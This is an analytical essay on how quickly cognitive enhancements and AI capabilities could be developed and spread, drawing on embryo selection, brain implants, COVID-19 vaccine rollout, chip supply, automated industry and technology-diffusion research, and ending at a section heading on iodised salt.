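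A gain of 57 points would take an average child to an IQ of 157, a level that about one person in 14,000 already has. A country of 60 million people has more than 4,000 such people. Creating people far ahead of everyone alive would require going well beyond the existing range, where IQ scores mean little and predictions are least reliable. But a large programme could make a very rare level of ability common within one group.

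The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested in *New Paper* (2013) that repeated selection might be one of only two ways to amplify human intelligence enough to change the prospects for safe AI this century. The other is to simulate a whole brain on a computer. MIRI was unsure whether the change would be for the better, since more intelligent people could also build dangerous AI sooner.

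The main technical obstacle is the second step. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but human cells are harder to work with and the safety requirements are much higher. Parents might also object because, after several rounds with many donors, the child would be less closely related to them than an ordinary child would be. Using fewer donors would preserve more relatedness but lead to inbreeding. However, a programme could spread the cost by using the same improved stock to produce many children.

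### Editing embryos

Selection can only choose from the variants that the parents or donors have. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the person's descendants can inherit the change. *Embryo Editing*, an analysis first written in 2016, lists some advantages of editing over selection. A clinic could edit a single embryo instead of creating and scoring a batch. If an embryo failed to implant, the next one could have the same edits, so the parents would not lose the benefit.

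The gain would depend on how many edits a laboratory could safely make and how much each one added. If, for illustration, each edit added a fifth of a point on average, 50 edits would be needed to add 10 points, and each edit could alter the wrong place or affect some other trait.

Editing also requires researchers to know which variant has the effect, while selection does not. A polygenic score can use a variant with no effect as a marker because it usually occurs next to the one that matters. Choosing an embryo with the marker therefore tends to select both variants, whereas editing only the marker would do nothing.

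Doctors have very little experience with edited children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. He targeted a single gene, and his work provides no evidence about intelligence. Many countries forbid pregnancies from edited embryos, so the usual sequence of small and then larger human trials has hardly begun.

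Gene-editing tools can improve every year, but a careful developer would want to follow the first edited children for many years before offering a stronger version. A developer who skipped this step could move much faster but would put the children at greater risk. The shortest possible research cycle therefore depends partly on how much harm a society or a secretive project will accept.

Editing could also affect adults if researchers found a way to change genes throughout a living brain. That would remove the wait for children to grow up. But much of the brain's structure forms early in life, so an edit that helps an embryo's brain develop might do nothing for an adult's.

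### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface can in principle improve an adult within months. A surgeon places electrodes in or near the brain, a computer learns to interpret their signals, and the user practises. In trials, such devices have helped people with paralysis to move a cursor, type and communicate. These gains may be life-changing for them, but they restore abilities that most people already have. For someone who can use a keyboard, typing with such a device may be slower.

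Bostrom doubted that brain implants would do much for healthy people, according to *SRG 4*, a discussion guide to his book on superintelligence. People already get information from computers through their eyes and send it back with their hands, with no risk of infection or bleeding in the brain. A faster connection helps only if the current one limits them. For example, someone who needs an hour to understand a proof would still need most of that hour if the text arrived instantly.

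A stronger case for enhancement would need a device that improves memory or reasoning itself. Nobody has measured a gain of that kind to compare with the few points from methylphenidate, so the lead it would give cannot be calculated, however quickly the hardware improves.

The number of users is small too. Neuralink, the best-known developer, said in September 2025 that twelve people had received its implant. At the end of that year its founder, Elon Musk, said the company would begin high-volume production in 2026 and almost entirely automate the surgery. These are the company's stated plans, and they concern devices for patients.

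A shortage of surgical capacity could limit access to brain implants long after factories could make enough of them. If 100 hospitals each performed four implant operations a day, 250 days a year, they would treat 100,000 people annually and take a century to reach 10 million. At the same rate, 5,000 hospitals would take two years. Automating the operation would matter mainly because it could let that many hospitals offer it without training thousands of brain surgeons.

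Improving an implant's electrodes is slow because it requires a new device, new trials and, for existing users, another operation. The software that interprets the signals can change without surgery, perhaps every few weeks. The first users might therefore improve quickly until the software had extracted everything useful from their existing electrodes.

Regulation may lengthen the development cycle in future. Carter (2026), in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, argues that current rules cover a device's physical safety, data privacy and network security, but not the possibility that someone could use it to influence the user's decisions. Carter's examples come from an analysis of laws in Singapore, not from attacks on patients. Still, a healthy customer might reasonably want proof that an implant could not be used this way before getting one, and a long-term effect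 on judgement would be much harder to test for than an infection.

Installing the electronics while the brain is still forming, as Vinge suggested, would bring back the wait of two decades.

### Could biological intelligence take off?

Participants in an online debate about gene editing asked whether people could rapidly improve themselves in the way some writers expect AI to. The person who raised the idea compared editing genes to a program editing its own source code. If people could improve themselves this way before anyone built human-level AI, they might stay ahead of it.

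Most of the replies concerned the length of a generation. One participant assumed that a self-improving AI could build its successor in weeks or months, while a human would need at least twelve years to grow up. On that view, a fast series of human improvements is impossible, but "a single great leap" remains possible if researchers learn to make dramatically more intelligent people without trial and error.

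Another participant objected that the age at which people can have children is irrelevant, since the person who thinks of an improvement need not be the parent of the next generation. The relevant period is the time from birth until someone can think better than their predecessors. This is correct, but it does not make the time between improvements much shorter. Twelve years is optimistic for a researcher, who needs knowledge as well as ability, and greater intelligence might even require a longer childhood.

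The debate also covered how much biology could raise human intelligence. Breeders have produced dogs and farm animals with traits that would hardly ever occur in the wild, so the most intelligent person alive is unlikely to mark the limit of what human genes allow. A critic replied that a one-in-a-trillion trait represents only about 40 successive halvings of the possibilities, and that breeders took millennia to achieve that much selection. The twelve laboratory rounds described above would apply as much in six years. However, breeders could watch each generation grow up and discard the failures, which nobody could do with children.

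Perhaps the most important objection was that enhanced people would not keep working on biology. Small changes to a human being may be easiest to make in genes, but large ones are probably easier to make in software. After one or two rounds of enhancement, the enhanced researchers might build a powerful AI and stop relying on the slow biological cycle. A 25-year wait would then limit the biological gains but not all of their consequences. By September 2026, though, AI was already writing much of the code at leading companies, so the first researchers from a programme started then would enter a field that had been changing for two decades.

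### The case for making people more intelligent

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), argued in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI.

His shortest argument is a reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would make it safer. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so an increase would probably help. He adds that good outcomes usually need more understanding than bad ones. Anyone can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Extra intelligence should therefore help people who want to solve a hard problem more than people who only want a large effect.

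The reversal test deals with humanity as a whole, so a gap between people needs a different test. Someone could believe that the world would be safer if everyone were 20% more able, but more dangerous if only one company's staff were.

Benson-Tilsen recognises that if only a few people could use a technology that makes its users more powerful, a minority with bad aims might capture it and escape society's rules, or the people with access might begin to behave badly. In his view, widespread enhancement would instead help the majority restrain such people. His claim that the technology would spread power explicitly depends on it being "made widely available". He gives reasons to want wide availability but does not explain how long it would take or who would pay.

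The time needed to grow up helps his case because enhanced children would spend two decades among ordinary parents, teachers and friends, and the public would have time to learn about them. But the benefits might then come too late, which weakens his case. If dangerous AI arrived within fifteen years, children born from the first successful programme would still be at school.

### One large step or a rapid series

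A rapid series of improvements is possible only if new versions arrive quickly, the same people can upgrade, each version adds a useful amount, and the added ability speeds up further research. The table compares the methods on these points.

| Method | Wait before users can do research | Can the same person upgrade? | Gain from one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Hours | Yes | Equivalent to 2 or 3 IQ points on average |
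| Embryo selection | Over 20 years | No | About 5 points from five embryos, if company figures hold |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory | Over 20 years, plus the laboratory rounds | No | Tens of points in theory |
| Germline editing | Over 20 years | No | Unknown |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Months | Software yes, electrodes only by surgery | None measured in healthy people |

Adults can use drugs and implants, but neither has shown a gain large enough to speed up research noticeably. Ordinary embryo selection adds too little, and the children take too long to grow up. The evidence is strongest against a rapid series of biological enhancements, each helping to develop the next, that starts with any of these methods in their present form. An implant that substantially improved reasoning would change this, since its users could work on the next version within the year.

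Repeated selection and extensive editing could raise intelligence in one large, sudden step, with no slightly less enhanced adults before the first enhanced ones. Anyone who knew about the programme would still have twenty years' warning while the children grew into their full abilities. A secret programme would remove much of that warning.

A rapid series of enhancements and a single step call for different precautions. Delay is dangerous during a rapid series because other people fall another version behind with each month they wait. After a single step, they can catch up as soon as they have the same method, although their children will always be younger than the first group. Most of the harm then depends on how large the step is and how many years others wait for access.

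## How fast production can be scaled up

Part of the wait for access is the time it takes to scale up manufacturing. While production is small, most people cannot get the enhancement at any price, and whoever controls the supply decides who gets it first.

Suppose a billion people want a headset that improves memory. The factories make 10 million in the first year and double their output every year, so total production after n years is 10 × (2^n − 1) million. The last customer waits about 6.7 years. With ten times as much capacity at the start, the wait falls to 3.5 years. If the factories start with the original capacity but double their output every six months, the wait is 3.8 years.

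The order in which people get headsets doesn't change these totals, but it determines who has a lead. A lottery would spread the first 10 million users across every country and class, while an auction would give the headsets to the rich. A government that owned the factories could keep all the headsets in its own country.

New versions can make a shortage permanent, even if the factories never stop working. If the factories make 100 million headsets a year, a new version comes out every two years, and 200 million favoured customers always buy the newest one, those customers take the entire output and nobody else ever gets a headset.

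### How the COVID-19 vaccines arrived so quickly

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-documented case of people deliberately shortening these stages. The early dates in the table come from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* and *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19*, which differ by a day on when the virus's genetic sequence was released. *Primum Non Nocere* gives the date of the first American authorisation.

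| Date | Event | Time since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 11 January 2020 | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence | |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settle the design of their vaccine | 2 or 3 days |
| Late February 2020 | Moderna delivers the vaccine for testing | 42 days |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives it | About 9 weeks |
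| 11 December 2020 | American regulators authorise a first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech | 11 months |
| April 2021 | The world reaches one billion doses | 15 months |
| About March 2022 | The total has passed 10 billion | 26 months |

A vaccine normally takes 7 to 10 years to develop, according to Physics Today's *R&D on today's coronavirus vaccines started in 2013*, while *COVID-19 clinical presentation, management, and epidemiology* puts the traditional figure at 15 years or longer.

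But much of the research was complete before the table begins. Both of the leading vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The biochemist Katalin Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman had found chemical changes that made mRNA provoke less inflammation and produce more protein. NIH credits their decades of work with making the 2020 timetable possible. Other researchers had learned to hold a viral protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, first for a common respiratory virus and then for the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH's *That Record-Breaking Sprint to Create a COVID-19 Vaccine* recounts that by January 2020, Barney Graham and his colleagues had a strategy, the technology and an industrial partner.

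Counted from the protein work in 2013, development took about seven years, which is close to normal. The eleven months are better evidence of how quickly a prepared team can produce the next version than of how quickly anyone can produce a first one.

Money helped speed up the remaining stages. The American programme Operation Warp Speed funded development and manufacturing at the same time, so companies could start making doses before they knew whether a vaccine worked. If trials take eight months and preparing a factory takes another eight, doing both at once saves eight months. If the factory costs $1 billion and the vaccine has an even chance of failing, the expected waste is $500 million, which is small compared with the cost of eight more months of a pandemic. Even so, the programme fell far short of its aim of delivering 300 million doses by January 2021.

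The regulator's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced its trial results, a delay that had nothing to do with science or factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper on rapid technological change, suggests that one reason may have been a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

A developer of cognitive enhancements could copy the parallel spending but would still be slower than the vaccine makers. PBS's *Years of research laid groundwork for speedy COVID-19 vaccines* points out that the virus was spreading so widely that researchers soon learned whether the shots worked. The full benefits and harms of an improvement in reasoning may take years to appear. Regulators would also have little reason to grant emergency authorisation to a product for healthy people.

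### Who got the vaccines first

The next table compares countries by income. Its figures come, in order of date, from the World Economic Forum (2021), EMPHNET's *UN analysis shows link between lack of vaccine equity and widening poverty*, Devex's *A year in COVID-19 vaccine inequity*, and Parikh and Ottenhoff's *The astoundingly unequal global COVID-19 response* (2022), which they have since updated.

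| Date | Measure | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Vaccinated | About half | Barely over 1% |
| September 2021 | At least one dose | 60% | Just over 3% |
| 21 December 2021 | At least one dose | 76% | 8.1% |
| 14 August 2024 | Fully vaccinated | Not given (world: 64.9%) | 27.8% |

KFF's *A Year of Vaccine Inequity* (2021) gives a figure of 7% for low-income countries a day earlier, rather than 8.1%, but the difference is too small to matter here. The World Health Organization and other bodies had aimed to vaccinate 40% of people by the end of 2021.

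High-income countries had vaccinated about half their people against COVID-19 by August 2021, and low-income countries still had not done so three years later. That lag is more than three times the eleven months it took to develop the vaccine. If a cognitive enhancement spread the same way and a new version came out every eleven months, high-income countries would be at least three versions ahead.

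Control of supply explains much of the early gap in Covid vaccination between countries. India has the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, the Serum Institute, and vaccinated its people faster after temporarily banning vaccine exports, according to The Guardian's *Wealthy countries have vaccinated far more people against Covid than poorer ones* (2022). Chile had no comparable factory, but it signed contracts before safety data were available and hosted clinical trials. By July 2022 it had vaccinated 90% of its people.

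The ONE Campaign reports that rich countries began sharing doses in earnest only in August 2021, when many of their own residents had received two doses and some had received three. Early recipients who got a third dose used supply that could have given someone else a first, much as the favoured customers did in the headset example. Rich countries promised to share more than 2.7 billion doses by the end of 2022. By August 2022 they had delivered 1.6 billion, and little demand for shared doses was left.

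Supply cannot explain the whole gap in 2024, because demand had also fallen. Some donated doses arrived close to their expiry date, and some health services struggled to give out the doses they had. Vaccination rates in the Guardian's figures also vary widely among countries with similar incomes. Cambodia had vaccinated 87% of its people and Rwanda 65%, but Nigeria only 11%. The rate in the United States was 67%, so poor countries could evidently catch up within about eighteen months if they had doses and an effective campaign.

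Governments also had a selfish reason to share vaccines, because infections abroad could produce new variants that reached their own citizens. They would have less reason to share an enhancement whose main benefit was an advantage over other countries, so a shortage of it might well last longer than the vaccine shortage did.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, but running it requires chips, and chips are slow to make. An advanced processor spends roughly three months in the factory, where it is built up layer by layer in hundreds of steps or more. Packaging and testing then take several weeks. A manufacturer with spare capacity therefore needs about four months to fill a large new order. One without spare capacity needs a new factory, which typically takes two to four years to build and equip. A data centre can be ready in one or two years, though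 connecting it to the electricity grid may take longer.

Memory chips and electric power were constraints in 2026. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Only three companies make it in large quantities, and one of them, SK Hynix, announced in October 2025 that it had already sold its 2026 chip output. A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

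These shortages affect training and serving differently. Training produces a new model, and serving means running it for users.

| Limit | Training a new model | Serving it to many people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of processors | Limits the size of the largest training run | Limits how many people can use the model at once |
| Memory | The chips must hold the model and its intermediate results | Often the tighter limit, since each conversation takes up memory too |
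| Electric power | One site, or a few closely linked ones, must have enough | Many scattered sites can share the load |
| Delays in sending data between chips | A limit on very large runs | Less important, since separate users' requests need not be linked |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. The paper allows for a further 10,000-fold increase before power and other limits stop growth, which would take about six years at the past rate. Chip production, shortages of data and delays within the hardware could limit training even if power did not.

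Serving capacity can grow faster because software improves as well. The paper estimates that computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the models become about ten times as efficient. Together, these allow developers to run about 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year. The efficiency figure comes partly from prices. In late 2022, processing a million tokens (fragments of words) with GPT-3.5 cost $20. Less than three years later, a better model cost $0.04.

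If a developer can initially serve 10 million people and five billion want the model, meeting the demand would take almost seven years with hardware growth alone, or just under two with the efficiency gains as well. That is a short wait compared with the one for the vaccines, but a long one for software. If a new model came out every six months, the last people served would be about four versions behind. The efficiency figure may be too optimistic, since a smaller model that does as well as a larger one on a test may be less useful in other work.

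The developer can benefit from its model without waiting for a new factory. When training ends, it can rent the chips it trained on to customers or use them to run copies of the model that work on the next one. In a software explosion, running those copies could be worth far more. If so, the company would have plenty of chips while the public faced a shortage.

### Factories that build factories

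Some writers expect manufacturing to accelerate. Early versions of this idea relied on molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler popularised. Tiny machines would build products by putting individual molecules in place, and could also build copies of themselves.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts from Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 exchange, several of which discuss nanofactories. Yudkowsky thought that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let its owner take over the world, because making more computers requires a long chain of suppliers. He thought a nanofactory with a library of designs might, because it could make its own parts and copy itself. If every factory copied itself daily, a group with a week's lead would have 128 times as many factories as its nearest rival.

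Yudkowsky himself raised two objections to this scenario. Someone still has to design and debug what factories make, so more factories do not immediately mean better weapons. Self-replication would also probably develop gradually. A factory might make 50%, then 90%, then 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from outside. If the supply of outside parts is fixed, factories that make 99% of their own parts can be 100 times as numerous as factories that make none, but growth then stops until the supply of the last 1% increases.

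*Social Implications of Nanotech* (Hanson, 2003) separates several assumptions that people tend to treat as one. Precise control of atoms would allow new products, such as cheaper computers and medical devices that float in the bloodstream. General-purpose factories would replace many specialised ones. Neither development requires a factory that can copy itself. Hanson thought that a local plant able to copy itself within a year could give the first company or army to build one a large and sudden cost advantage. The size of that advantage would depend on how expensive manufacturing had been just before, and its suddenness would depend on how long the copying took.

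Hanson doubted that such independence was likely. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he wrote that people had become rich through a worldwide division of labour and would probably not give it up soon. In "Whither Manufacturing?", a post from the 2008 exchange, he wrote that there was "no general law of increasingly local production". He thought the many people who imagined a fridge-sized home appliance that could make almost anything had generalised too far from the personal computer.

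Large plants can often make goods more cheaply. When a factory processes bulk materials, output rises roughly with the volume of its equipment, but cost rises with the surface area. A plant with 1,000 times the volume therefore costs only about 100 times as much, and each unit costs a tenth as much to make. But small plants save on transport, deliver faster and can offer more variety, and politics can favour either size. Hanson added that manufacturers often do not know exactly how they achieve their quality, which makes it hard to automate their skilled workers' jobs. He thought fully automatic manufacturing might require AI with human abilities.

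If he is right, a small group is less likely to be able to build a secret industry. But one government or company could more easily restrict access, because a few large plants are easier to control than millions of small ones.

### How quickly an automated economy could double

More recent versions of the argument start with AI that can do human work and with fairly ordinary robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they thought could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories double in number about once a year. In the last stage, nanotechnology cuts the doubling time to weeks or days. Davidson and MacAskill later discussed the same stages and the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

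The first two stages rely on technology that people can already examine, while the third depends on machines nobody has built. Simple growth models can easily allow doubling times of a week or less, as Hanson noted in a passage quoted in IEET's *Next Big Thing*, so they do not settle the question.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) instead used American data to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots replaced its workers, it used the production methods of 2017, and it made no new discoveries. The government's input-output tables for 2017 record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record the equipment each one owns. With robots in place of workers, the economy can make every input it needs, including more robots.

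He estimated that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years including construction time. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double in size every 20 months. Today, people consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would be of little use without workers to run them.

Robots would not have to be especially cheap. A robot that costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would barely change Binder's growth rate.

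The start would be much slower. Binder expected total production to take several years to double, because robots and the machine tools needed to build them are scarce today. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. An enhancement that needed the same machinery could become harder to get during the early years of an industrial explosion.

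The calculation is a useful check on claims about weekly doubling, but it assumes that AI and robots can do all the relevant work. Its 402 industries are also broad categories, and an average for a whole industry can hide a single part that almost nobody knows how to make. For example, one company makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In reply to a related objection, Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. That holds if workers can move to the remaining task quickly, which is harder if the task takes ten years to learn.

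### Materials, energy and regulation

Binder does not expect minerals to stop the growth, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Even if mining became ten times as expensive, it would take up only about a tenth of output. The exception is oil, whose cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold.

Energy is a more serious constraint. Coal and natural gas could last much longer than oil, but burning them at that scale would do great damage to the climate. Binder estimates that an economy using solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead would take closer to two years than one to double. Solar power also shows how much costs can fall as manufacturers gain experience. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the price of solar panels had fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity had grown more than 100,000-fold.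 The price therefore fell by roughly a quarter with each doubling of capacity.

Permits, safety rules or a ban on robots could slow construction. Binder thinks regulation is unlikely to stop it completely because the factories would move to a more permissive state or country. If he is right, regulation would affect which country was ahead more than it would help prevent a gap.

Binder also dismisses the time needed to adopt the technology. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error", given that nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But a few years matter a great deal to the size of a lead. By his own calculation, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

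### When production would stop being a brake

Production no longer limits who gets a version when factories can supply everyone who wants it before the next one comes out. How hard this is depends on the length of the research cycle. The table shows the share of total demand that factories would have to meet in the first year, assuming that output doubles every year, as in Binder's automated economy.

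| Research cycle | Share of demand met in the first year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 33% |
| 3 years | 14% |
| 5 years | 3.2% |
| 10 years | 0.1% |

A modest first factory would be enough for a drug that is replaced every ten years, because output could double each year. If a new version came out every year, everyone would need it before output had doubled once, so manufacturers would have to build the capacity before the product existed.

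Production can be scaled up quickly if the same plant can make successive versions of a product. Makers of mRNA vaccines can change the genetic sequence and keep most of the production process, and a new AI model can run on the same chips as the last one. But the plant also needs spare capacity, enough energy and a reliable supply of every part it cannot make. If a new model needs ten times as much computing power per user as the old one, the existing chips can serve only a tenth as many people.

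Mass production alone would not make some enhancements widely available. Implants require surgery, so people would still have to wait for an operation even if implants were plentiful. Whoever owns the factories must also be willing to sell the product instead of keeping it for private use.

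## How fast technologies reach most people

Even after factories can supply everyone, people may take years to buy a product, and longer to learn to use it well. In the simple model of the lead, this wait is often the largest part of the adoption lag L. Economists and marketing researchers have measured the wait for products from spinning machines to mobile phones, and their estimates depend heavily on what they count.

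### What researchers count

There are three common measures of how far a technology has spread:

- **Arrival** is the date when a country starts to use the technology at all.
- **The share of users** is the percentage of people, households or firms that have it.
- **Intensity of use** is how much of it a country uses, such as telephones or kilowatt-hours of electricity per person.

A country with one transplant hospital counts as having kidney transplants by the first measure, even if most patients who need one never get one. A family with a single light bulb and a family that cooks and heats with electricity both count as users, but the second may use fifty times as much.

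Economists call the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country an adoption lag. "Arrival lag" is a clearer name here because this period differs from L at both ends. It starts at invention, when there may be no usable product yet, and ends when a country's first users get the technology, not when most of its people do.

Another measure, the usage lag, is closer to L. *World Technology Usage Lags*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, calculates how many years earlier the United States had used each of ten technologies as intensively as 185 countries did. For example, Vietnam reached the American level of 1980 for personal computers per person in 1994, according to *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), so its usage lag was 14 years. *World Technology Usage Lags* found that these lags were large, and that a country far behind in one technology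 was usually far behind in others. The same people therefore tend to wait each time, as the case for compounding assumes.

### The S-curve and the Bass model

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches plotted the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed. In each state the share followed the S-shaped curve that later researchers found for many other products.

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, proposed an explanation in 1969 that is still the standard model for new products. He assumed that some people buy a product independently, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, and that others buy it because people around them already have it. If F is the share of eventual buyers who own the product so far, then

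share of remaining buyers who buy this year = p + qF

The parameter p measures independent buying, and q measures imitation. Suppose 1,000 households will eventually buy a product, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.4. In the first year, 2% of them buy it, or 20 households. In the second year, 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 2.8% of the remaining 980 buy it, or about 27. Once half of the households own it, 22% of the remaining 500 buy it within a year, or 110. Sales then fall because fewer households are left to buy.

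The table shows how long the product takes to reach 10%, 50% and 90% of its eventual buyers if they buy continuously instead of once a year.

| p | q | 10% own it | 50% own it | 90% own it | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 2.9 years | 7.4 years | 12.5 years | 9.6 years |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.8 years | 5.6 years | 10.5 years | 8.7 years |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 2.1 years | 4.6 years | 7.2 years | 5.1 years |

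Doubling p, for instance by advertising more, brings everyone's purchase forward by one or two years but barely changes the time between early and late buyers. Doubling q, the imitation parameter, nearly halves that time. Imitation therefore affects the first users' lead more than advertising does, because the lead depends on how long other people wait after them.

An enhancement that helped its users beat their rivals might have a high q, because anyone whose colleagues had it would feel pressure to follow. Fear of side effects could lower q if people watched their colleagues for several years before copying them.

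The model counts only people who will eventually buy. F can reach 100% even if 90% of the population never buys the product, so a fast S-curve does not show that most people have it. The basic version also assumes that the product stays the same while it spreads, which fits computers poorly.

### Two centuries of new technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long after their invention 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

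Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and also measured how intensively each technology was used. Because records rarely show when a country first used a technology, they inferred the date from the shape of its growth curve there. Use typically multiplies quickly just after a technology arrives and then grows more steadily, so a curve that is still bending sharply suggests the technology probably arrived recently. They measured intensity by the height of the curve, after adjusting for the country's income.

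Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of their estimates, which were imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology well before its invention. In the rest, a technology reached a country an average of 42 years after its invention. The average for each technology ranged from six years for the internet to 130 for mechanised cotton spindles.

They then looked for trends by comparing technologies with different invention dates. The table gives the values that their fitted trends imply for technologies invented in three different years. "Western" includes North America, much of western Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand.

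| Year of invention | Arrival lag, Western countries | Arrival lag, other countries | Difference | Intensity in other countries, relative to Western ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 14 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 3 years | 24% |

New technologies now reach poorer countries almost as soon as they reach richer ones, but the difference in how much people use them has grown. Estimates of this difference already allow for poorer countries' lower incomes, so the difference in actual use per person is larger. The trend in use is much less regular than the trend in arrival times, and explains only about a tenth of the variation between countries and technologies.

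Both sides of the debate can use these results. Someone who expects leads to stay small can point out that the delay between rich and poor countries has shrunk from four decades to a few years. If "most people can have it" means that the technology is on sale in their country, that claim is truer than ever. Someone who expects early users to pull away can reply that a country with a quarter as many computers as a rich country, relative to income, has not caught up, no matter when its first computer arrived.

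The formula for the lead leaves out this second kind of gap because it assumes that everyone else gets the full benefit of a version after L years. If they only ever get a quarter of the benefit, they stay behind even when L is close to zero.

The history of incomes suggests that the uneven spread of technology can widen the gap between countries. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their trends in technology adoption into a model of economic growth, the spread of technology alone widened the gap 2.9-fold, compared with an actual increase of 3.9-fold. In the model, late arrival of technologies explained a large part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explained the divergence in the twentieth. The simulation assumes that 25 technologies are representative of all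 technologies. Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why intensity of use diverged, but they mention possible obstacles such as a lack of credit, resistance from interest groups, and a shortage of things a technology needs, such as roads for cars.

Poorer countries can catch up partway on every technology and still end up further behind on newer ones than on older ones. Comin and Mestieri's results are therefore compatible with earlier evidence of convergence. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year, which would close half of a gap in 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. That paper followed each technology over time, while Comin and Mestieri compared the levels at which older and newer technologies eventually settle.

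### Have digital technologies ended the divergence?

Fink and colleagues, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, added mobile networks, electric cars, and wind and solar power to the same kind of data. Across 31 technologies, they found an average arrival lag of 41 years, and developing economies used them about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks arrived after only two years on average, and developing economies appeared to use them 35% more intensively than advanced ones.

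The mobile network figures include everyone who lives within range of a signal, even people who don't own a phone, so they give less support than they seem to for the argument that slow cycles keep leads small. When Fink and colleagues measured actual use, the old gap remained, with intensity of about 43% for mobile phones and 44% for the internet. Their finding that intensity has begun to converge for technologies invented since 1990 is based entirely on the three generations of mobile networks.

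Solar power and electric cars had long arrival lags of 56 and 37 years, much of which comes from the dates used for their invention. Fink and colleagues count electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, so the lag includes decades that engineers spent trying to make a battery good enough for ordinary drivers. Those decades are part of the research cycle, not L. An average arrival lag of 40 years therefore does not mean that most people wait 40 years after the first users.

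### Do technologies that improve faster also spread faster?

If they do, quicker research might not increase the lead, because L would shrink along with T. Woo and Magee (2017) tested this in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, using 18 products in the United States, from cars and washing machines to tablets and hospital scanners. For each product, they compared how fast people adopted it with how much its main underlying technology improved each year, such as the number of transistors on a chip or an electric motor's power relative to its weight.

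Products with faster-improving technology spread faster at first. Allowing for price and type of customer, adoption grew 24% faster with an extra ten percentage points of improvement a year, until 10% of customers had the product. The effect was weaker between 10% and 30%. Between 30% and 50% it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The technologies kept improving at about the same rate throughout, so Woo and Magee concluded that adoption slows in its later stages because the market fills up.

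Faster improvement also doesn't speed up a technology's spread enough to keep early users' lead constant. Chips improved by 36% a year, about twelve times as fast as electric motors at 3%, but the same estimates imply that a product based on chips would at first spread only about twice as fast as one based on motors. Users who always had the latest version would therefore move further ahead while others waited.

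Even the modest effect may be partly spurious. Most of the fast-improving products went on sale after 1970, when American households were richer and already had electricity, while all the motor-driven appliances went on sale before 1940. Woo and Magee did not separate the effect of the rate of improvement from the effect of the launch date. Every product in their sample also reached more than half its market, so the results don't cover technologies that improved quickly but never caught on.

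Rapid improvement can delay adoption if people wait for the next version. A buyer can replace a disappointing phone after two years, but someone who expects a much better brain implant soon has a strong reason to put off surgery.

### Iodised salt, an enhancement that reached most people

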